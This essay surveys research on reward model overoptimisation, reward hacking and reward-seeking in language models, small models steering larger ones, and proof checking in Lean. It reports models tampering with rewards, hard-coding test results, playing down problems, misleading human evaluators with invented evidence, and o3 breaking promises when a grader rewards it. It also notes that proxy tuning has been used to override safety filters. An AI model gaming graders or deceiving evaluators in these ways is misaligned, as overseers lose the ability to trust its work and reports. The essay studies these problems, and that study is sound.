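A reward model trained on imperfect judgements has errors, and a planner that trains against it for long enough tends to find them. This is most worrying when the evaluator stays fixed while the planner keeps improving. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design of this kind in a 2022 position paper. Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* quotes the abstract, which describes agents with a predictive world model and "behavior driven through intrinsic motivation".

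In LeCun's design, motivation comes from an *intrinsic cost* module, which measures the agent's discomfort from moment to moment. Engineers write this module, and it never learns, because LeCun wanted to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. A trainable *critic* predicts future discomfort so that the agent can choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. The critic roughly corresponds to the valence predictor in Byrnes's account of the brain, and the intrinsic cost module corresponds to the hypothalamus.

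Byrnes thinks such an agent might be controllable and kind, as LeCun hopes, but only if somebody works out what to write in the module, which nobody has done. Byrnes agreed with a reader who suggested that this was basically the whole alignment problem. Freezing the module prevents drift, but it also preserves any mistakes the engineers made, while the world model and critic get better at finding plans that exploit those mistakes.

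Some mistakes in reward functions are hard to avoid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will bring it about. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn might reward hours spent at a desk. This works as long as studying is the easiest way to fill those hours.

### How the true reward rises and falls

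In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model optimises against a fixed reward model. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

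They used *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

Both methods move the answers away from what the original model would have written. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum covers all possible answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to give a certain answer once in 1,000 times and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d. They found that these formulas fit the gain in gold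 score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. The table uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
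| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The answers are best at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance they are no better than the original model's, and beyond that they are worse. The proxy's score keeps rising, so someone who watches only that score won't see the decline.

These constants are chosen for easy arithmetic. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach d = 5, but the largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, so its fit to the larger experiment was a real prediction.

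In the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward declines more gradually, returning to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak instead of twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. But distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model to get the same improvement.

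The decline requires errors that get worse as the answers become less like those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the true rewards and the noise both follow bell curves, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true rewards, an answer that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. Noise makes progress slower than it looks, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

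### Larger evaluators and larger planners

As the reward model grew, its errors did less damage, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In the worked example, halving β to 0.05 would move the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and double its height to 5. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

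Enlarging the policy comes closer to testing whether a fixed goal system can keep steering a planner as it grows. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. They had thought the larger policy might exploit the reward model sooner, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also almost the same.

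This is encouraging for small goal systems, but it rests on only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Because the gold model defined the true reward, the experiment did not capture any difference between what people approve of and what they want.

### How the laws have held up

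The reinforcement learning formula also fits some methods that have no separate reward model, called *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so these data don't show which of Gao's two shapes is right. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

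Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the planner learns about those rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. Whatever method it uses, its average gain is at most

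σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the question. If K is smaller than the data term, the gain grows with √K, which is d, so the formula reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. If the data term is smaller, further optimisation cannot raise the limit on the gain and may exploit errors in the reward model.

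More data raises the limit slowly. When p = 1, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by about 37 per cent.

The formula does not depend on the planner's size or ability. But the proof assumes that the original model has no information about which answers are better, and pretrained language models have a good deal. This is why the strong student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments could do better than the judgements they learned from. The limit applies only to what can be learned from the comparisons.

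Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true reward grew with √(ln M), as predicted, even when about a third of the preference labels were wrong. A curve in ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers, so they did not cover a policy that keeps learning.

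The evidence on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, is mostly individual exploits rather than curves like these. Developers often train such models on tasks a program can mark, such as writing code that passes tests. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on the test set or play down problems in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* presents four games with different loopholes, one of which let the model tamper with its reward. Language models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

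### A car that never merges

The result for policy size seems to conflict with an earlier study. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed rewards in four settings, including traffic control and a simulated epidemic. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, and how finely the agents could observe and act. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

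In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged normally, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 25 metres per second. If one car instead waits forever, its journey never ends, but the average speed rises to 28.5 because the other 19 cars can drive at 30.

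In some settings, behaviour looked fine as capability increased, until the agent found the exploit and the true reward abruptly collapsed. Testing only the smaller agents would not have revealed the problem.

Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the original, whereas Pan and his co-authors looked at where each agent ended up. The rewards in Pan's study also contained a specific flaw that an agent either found or missed, but the errors of a learned reward model are probably more diffuse. So Gao's result for policy size doesn't show that larger planners are safe in general, particularly where a small change in strategy would greatly increase the reward.

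A proxy reward is harmless if raising it never lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, such a proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. This leaves designers little room for a proxy that is imperfect but harmless.

### Training that misleads human evaluators

A planner can also exploit the errors of human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human preferences. The tasks were questions about a long passage and programming problems, and the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer.

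Training made the answers more convincing but did not make them correct more often. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

The preferences rewarded answers that looked right, and that was easier to achieve than correctness, although nobody had trained the model to deceive. The evaluators might have caught more errors with more time, but people supervising a much more capable planner will often be short of time too.

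### Planners that reason about their grader

A planner can exploit an evaluator without having any concept of it. The car on the slip road learned only that stopping was rewarded. A language model, however, may have read about how developers train language models, and it can reason about what its *grader*, the program or model that scores its work, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and behaves according to what it believes the grader rewards.

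*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), written by one of the study's authors, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A well-known game-playing program steered a boat in circles to collect points, which was reward hacking even though the program had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a test but do the work honestly because it expects the grader to catch it. It would be reward-seeking, even though it behaves exactly as its designers wanted.

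This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader acts like a model that wants to help whenever the grader rewards helping. The researchers therefore applied the conflict test. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy learned that graders reward one style of code while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

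grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it) − (rate when the grader's opponent wants it)

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. A negative gap means the model sides with the opponent.

The opponent is necessary because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. Teaching the preferences through documents, instead of stating them in the prompt, makes the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognise a test. As a check, the researchers also trained models that each tried to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party on short coding tasks.

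They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described a disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's leadership over whether finishing the task or being honest matters more.

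| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have shown an improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that a late version, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after noticing a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

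The late model passes the change test very well if we treat the grader as the goal system, because its behaviour follows the grader's target even when that target is reversed. It fails if we treat the people the grader was supposed to represent as the goal system. A model like this is close to a pure indifferent planner, and nobody knows what it would do when it believes nothing is grading it.

The results come from unreleased versions of a single model family, and the trend varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong user's course project, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This might be due to differences in how much and what kind of training the two models received, or in how well the documents changed their beliefs. Reinforcement learning does not seem to produce reward-seeking every time.

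### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that it doesn't directly reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to study natural selection:

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, T) / (average w)

T is 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies each answer's frequency before rescaling. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher w. Suppose a fifth of answers mention the grader, and these happen to be better answers, so w is 1.5 for them and 1 for the others. The covariance is 0.08 and the average w is 1.1, so the share that mentions the grader rises by 0.07, to 27 per cent. After ten such updates it is over 90 per cent. If no answers had mentioned the grader at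 the start, the share would have stayed at zero.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a related framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Learning what the grader rewards can help on many tasks, whereas a particular trick may work on only one.

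Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, each of which makes a successful strategy 1 per cent more common relative to the alternatives. If all the updates come from one task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of pleasing the grader both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each needing its own trick, each trick gets only ten updates and grows by about 10 per cent, while the general habit still benefits from all 1,000. Even if the habit began 1,000 times rarer than each trick, it ends up about 19 times as common as each trick.

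In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater task variety can similarly make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start. But honestly trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy, and it benefits from variety in the same way. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, so accurate graders may matter as much as varied tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise describes such motives as far from certain to arise, and argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would score well in training.

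### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. In the best-of-n table, stopping at d = 3 gives up only 16 per cent of the possible gain, while continuing to d = 10 loses all of it. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests a KL limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much preference data would justify raising the limit by only about 2.3.

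Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though they thought the result might depend on their training settings. A limit on average divergence can also miss a rare but serious change. If a model goes from giving a harmful answer once in 1,000 times to giving it every time, but only on one prompt in 10,000, the average rises by only about 0.0007.

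Another remedy is to refresh the reward model with new judgements as the planner changes, so that the evaluator is no longer frozen. If developers use k reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance, Gao and colleagues estimate that the true reward becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 6, a single reward model gives a gain of 0.6, and four give 4.8. Each doubling of k adds 2.1, but going from one reward model to two takes one extra round of judgements, while going from four to eight takes four extra rounds. The formula keeps α and β constant from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It also depends on the new judgements being as good as the old ones. The evaluators in Jiaxin Wen's study became less reliable as the model got better at convincing them, so their fresh labels would have carried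 their mistakes into the next reward model.

Developers can also use an *ensemble* of several reward models that score each answer separately. If three models give an answer 9, 8 and 2, using the lowest score stops the planner from gaining by fooling two of them. This resembles the suggestion that a brain with many separate drives is harder to fool. An ensemble requires several times as much computation, and a cautious score may also reject unusual answers that are good. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often share errors. For example, if every model has learned to favour long answers, the lowest score will favour them too.

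Changing the question the evaluator answers can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, but the researchers still had to include harmless models in training to limit false alarms.

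Reward-seeking is harder to fix, since punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only teach it more about what the grader punishes. One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that a known exploit is acceptable. Using the exploit then doesn't go against the developers' wishes, so training is less likely to teach the model to put the grader ahead of them. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still generalise badly, and developers can only write such a prompt for exploits they have thought of.

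## Small models that give instructions to larger ones

Training labels and reward models steer a planner by changing its parameters, or weights. Most users of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) can't change its weights, because the company that owns it only lets them send text and read replies. A small model can still steer the large one while it runs, by adding instructions to the text it receives. If the company also reveals the large model's word probabilities, the small model can adjust those.

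### Learning to give advice

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models to write advice for larger ones, which they call students. Training repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several alternative pieces of advice, for instance eight.
2. The student attempts the task once with each piece of advice.
3. A program or another model scores the results.
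4. The advisor's weights change to make the more successful advice more likely. The student's weights stay the same.

The size of each change depends on how far a score lies from its group's average, measured in standard deviations. If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful pieces of advice then each count as about +1.7, and the other six as about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advisor learns nothing from that task.

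To save money, the researchers trained each advisor with a cheap student model and then paired it with a frontier model. This is also a good test of whether an advisor can keep steering a student that grows more capable.

| Task | Cheap student, alone and advised | Frontier student, alone and advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, share correct | 64.8% and 76.8% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 67.2% and 85.6% (GPT-5.2) |
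| Translation from Kalamang, score out of 100 | 33.1 and 45.8 (GPT-4o mini) | 46.2 and 47.8 (GPT-5) |
| Software repairs, average steps | 19.1 and 14.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 31.7 and 26.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The tax result is impressive but comes from 25 test cases, so the advisor added only four or five correct answers. On translation, most of the benefit disappeared with the larger student. Although few Kalamang texts exist, most of what the advisor had learned about the language was already in GPT-5.

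Advice from an untrained small model can make a larger model less accurate. Before training, the tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8 to 52.0 per cent. The untrained software advisor made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster but reduced the share of problems it solved from 61.2 to 52.6 per cent. Training the advisor restored the original share and kept most of the speed gain.

In the software tasks, the advisor wrote only once every five steps, or about six times per problem with Gemini 3 Pro, but it still cut that model's steps by 17 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) Early in training the advisor wrote long, general plans, while later it might suggest a single search command that would find the relevant code.

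Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the student model decide when to request advice, but frontier models rarely requested it. A planner may therefore not consult a slow goal system at the right moments. Someone has to set a schedule for the advice, or something other than the planner has to trigger it.

### Preferences a planner cannot guess

A more capable planner may learn tax law or Kalamang for itself, but no amount of general ability will tell it that a particular user likes ten-word book reviews. To test advice of this kind, Asawa and colleagues invented users with hidden preferences about the length of reviews, their reading level, or the style of worked solutions to maths problems. The advisor saw the user's name and had to discover the preference from scores alone. For length, the score was

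reward = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

If a user wants a 10-word review, one of 20 words scores 0.5 and one of 500 words scores 0.02. Before training, the advisor recommended a review of 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein* for such a user. After training, it recommended eight to ten words.

The advisor had 7 billion parameters and trained with GPT-4o mini as its student. With GPT-5 as the student instead, it obtained 85 to 100 per cent of the possible reward on the three tasks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for optimised fixed prompts. Access to the preferences was only part of the advantage. The advisor could also pick out the one relevant preference and put it in terms the student would act on. In a larger test with 100 users and GPT-4o mini, a prompt that listed everyone's preferred length raised the average reward from 0.62 to only 0.63, while the advisor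 raised it to 0.85.

Of the experiments with written instructions, this one comes closest to a small holder of values steering a large planner. It includes a simple change test, in which a different name in the request makes the same student write 1,000 words instead of ten. The preferences contain very little information. Choosing a length between 10 and 1,000 words takes about 10 bits, and the two likes or dislikes that make up the maths preferences take 2 bits.

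If a user's tastes changed, the advisor would have to learn the new preference from further scores, but the student would not need retraining. The advisor's learning can be slow. The researchers estimate that 20 passes through 200 examples, with eight attempts at each, would take 32,000 calls to the student.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when the advice conflicts with the planner's goals, because GPT-5 presumably had no strong preference about the length of a review. The researchers expect strong models to ignore irrelevant advice, and an advisor trained on review length did no harm when they used it on maths, translation and coding tasks. This is convenient for users, but a planner that can ignore irrelevant advice can also ignore relevant advice that conflicts with its own goals.

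Advice also improves a planner less than training it directly does. When a 3-billion-parameter advisor helped a 7-billion-parameter student with Kalamang, the student improved about 70 per cent as much as it did with reinforcement learning.

### A small model that assigns the work

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) gave a small model more control in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. Their Conductor, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, has 7 billion parameters and divides each problem among up to seven larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sets subgoals like a manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but it writes them in ordinary language for models that are already skilled.

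The Conductor reasons briefly and then writes three lists of equal length: which worker takes each step, what that worker should do, and which earlier answers it may see. For a programming problem about counting certain stretches of a list, the plan was

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Model 2 | Model 0 |
| Subtask | Find an efficient counting method | Write it in Python |
| Earlier answers shown | None | All |

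The last worker's answer becomes the Conductor's answer. In training, the Conductor earned a reward of 1 if that answer was correct, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if a program couldn't read the lists. Training took only 960 problems and 200 rounds of updates on two graphics processors. Nielsen and colleagues think the strong workers made learning easier, because even a rough plan often led to a correct answer.

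The Conductor averaged 77.27 per cent over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, while GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.78. The Conductor beat every worker on every benchmark, though sometimes by less than a point. These workers are no longer the leading models, but the comparison is useful because the Conductor was much smaller than any of them.

Always using the best single worker for each benchmark would have given an average of 75.8, which accounts for about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead. The rest must come from choosing workers problem by problem, combining their answers or giving them better instructions. The lead was larger when the workers had tight limits on how much they could write and reason. The Conductor then averaged 72.35 on four benchmarks, while the best single worker averaged 64.14, or 67.60 with five times the writing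 allowance.

The quality of the instructions mattered too. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions, but it wrote poorer instructions and scored lower on coding problems. A small model apparently needs enough language ability to write clear instructions if it is to direct larger ones.

The Conductor is only partly a goal system. It directs models that are better at the work than it is, but its goal comes from the user's question, and those models pursue the same goal. The Conductor shows that a small model can organise a large model's abilities, which is easier than getting the large model to serve values it doesn't share.

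### Shifting the large model's word probabilities

Advice works only if the large model acts on it. *Proxy tuning* avoids this by changing the large model's choice of words directly. A language model gives every possible next word a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, a program raises the number e (about 2.7) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, changed the scores before this conversion:

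new score = L + α(T − U)

L is the large model's score for a word. T is the score from a small model that developers have tuned to behave as they want, and U is that small model's score before tuning. The strength α is normally 1.

Suppose the large model is solving a problem and has three candidates for the next word. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses these words to illustrate how a small reasoning model can make a larger one check its work. The scores here are invented.

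| Next word | L | T | U | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 11% |
| We | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 24% | 11% |
| Wait | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9% | 79% |

The large model would probably have continued with "Now", but the shift leads it to write "Wait" and reconsider. With α at 0.5, the two words would each have a probability of 38 per cent. Where tuning hasn't changed the small model's scores, T − U is zero and the large model's probabilities stay the same, so the small model contributes only what it learned in tuning.

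Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer larger, untuned models from the same family. On average, this closed 91 per cent of the gap between the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and a version that Meta, its developer, had tuned directly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure was 88 per cent. This is another encouraging growth test, because the same pair worked almost as well when the planner was about five times larger.

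Proxy tuning matched direct tuning on manners but not on skill, a difference the average doesn't show. Both methods cut the large model's rate of toxic replies from 67 per cent to zero. On arithmetic word problems, proxy tuning raised accuracy from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, while direct tuning raised it to 51.8 per cent.

A small model can improve a much better large one, because this method adjusts the large model's output using only the change that tuning made to the small model's output. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on recent news and used it to shift GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about current events. The small model was right 37.2 per cent of the time, yet it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

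Zhang and colleagues applied the method to long chains of reasoning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter guide raised the scores of a model 21 times its size by a relative 21.5 per cent on mathematics, science and coding. This closed 30 to 45 per cent of the gap to similar models trained to reason. The guide did more than insert a useful word, since the large model often repeated itself when the researchers forced it to write "Wait" every time it tried to finish.

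Proxy tuning can also let a small model override what a large model's developers trained it to do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same arithmetic to override a model's safety filters, a rare test of what happens when the two models conflict. The method works equally well for good and bad goals. It requires running two small models at every word, so the goal system is small but not slow.

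### Weak managers without training

The Conductor and the advisors learned from the results of their instructions. Managers without such training have done worse. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Rui Liu (2026) paired a manager that could only read and write text with a worker that could edit and run code, to fix real software bugs. Liu used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the weak one.

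| Manager | Worker | Bugs fixed | Same worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 62% of 200 | 51% of 200 |
| Weak | Weak | 42% of 50 | 44% of 50 |

The strong model alone fixed 60 per cent, so the weak worker did about as well with its guidance. Most of the benefit came from the strong model directing the investigation and planning the repair. When the strong model only reviewed finished work, the pair fixed 53 per cent.

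With the weak manager, the worker fixed 21 bugs instead of 22, but Rui Liu warns that identical runs can differ by more than that. It is safer to conclude that the manager didn't help, despite using about five times as much text. It wrote plausible plans with wrong file names or a mistaken diagnosis, and the worker followed them faithfully, so the manager's mistakes ended up in the result.

The study did not test a weak manager over a strong worker, the arrangement that matters most for a small goal system. Rui Liu mentions a report that this arrangement can outperform a uniform team by 31 per cent and credits it to "Khattab et al.", but the figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. On a web research test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managing copies of the stronger Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42, while a team of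 only Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32.

The gain appeared only for Claude models, and it may not be real even for them. Another table in the revised paper gives the all-strong Claude team 0.43:

| Weaker and stronger model | Weak manager, strong workers | Strong manager, weak workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
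| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

In the GPT and Gemini families, putting a weak manager over strong workers lowered the team's score by more than a third. Teams with a strong manager and weak workers scored slightly lower still, though the differences are small for a test of about 100 questions.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) comes closer to a growth test. It kept the manager at 8 billion parameters while enlarging the workers from 1.7 billion to 32 billion. The score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, rose only from 23.0 to 23.6. The manager limited the team, so almost all of the larger workers' extra ability went unused.

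Whether a small model helps a larger one seems to depend largely on training. Asawa and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because the same small advisor hurt its student's performance on the tax task before training and improved it afterwards. The results with untrained managers probably understate what a small model can do once it has learned how its workers respond.

### Obedience and measurable success

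The advisors, the Conductor and Rui Liu's managers all directed models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the planners were cooperative before the small model gave them any instructions. Proxy tuning is the exception, because the Llama 2 models it steered had no such training and their tendency to answer helpfully came from the small pair.

The advisors and the Conductor also needed measurable success, such as a correct tax bill or a review of the right length. Many goals have no such measure. For example, a user who wants advice that is good for them in the long run cannot score each reply as it arrives, so training an advisor for that goal would require a judge. Asawa and colleagues already used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a review's reading level suited its reader. An advisor trained against such a judge for long enough could learn to make the student exploit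 the judge's mistakes, much as a language model exploits the errors of a fixed reward model.

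## Checking work that the checker could not have produced

An advisor can exploit a judge's mistakes only if the judge makes some. For some kinds of work, a small program can almost infallibly check results it could never have produced.

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 50-digit primes by hand takes about 2,500 one-digit multiplications, while finding them by trial division could take around 10⁴⁸ divisions. Much faster ways of factoring exist, but on ordinary computers all the published ones still take far longer than the multiplication.

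Sudoku works the same way. To check a completed grid, a checker only needs to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are still in place. If it didn't check the clues, it would accept the solution to a different puzzle.

Many true claims have no check this short. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one.

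### The kernel of a proof assistant

In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or AI systems write mathematical proofs as code that a program can check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's *kernel*, a small trusted component that has to check every proof before it counts.

The kernel accepts a step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it, given the axioms and the results the kernel has already accepted. It rejects a proof if any step does not follow or if the conclusion differs from the stated theorem. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, but the gap appears in a list of the theorem's assumptions.

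Lean can accept a statement as well formed even when it is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof.

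The programmer Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. The prover's ability and motives are then irrelevant. A planner opposed to the goal system would gain nothing by writing a deceptive proof, provided the proof checker's kernel had no bugs.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a "proof" that the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, is false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities. An unchanging kernel is therefore exposed to the same danger as a fixed reward model.

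Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision, along with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. An AI system therefore helped build a checker for AI-written proofs, but the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so nobody had to trust Claude that it was correct. Compiler bugs could still cause errors. The developers therefore also made a version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both.

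Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

### Seventeen million lines

These checks had their biggest test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the function ζ equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines in total. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

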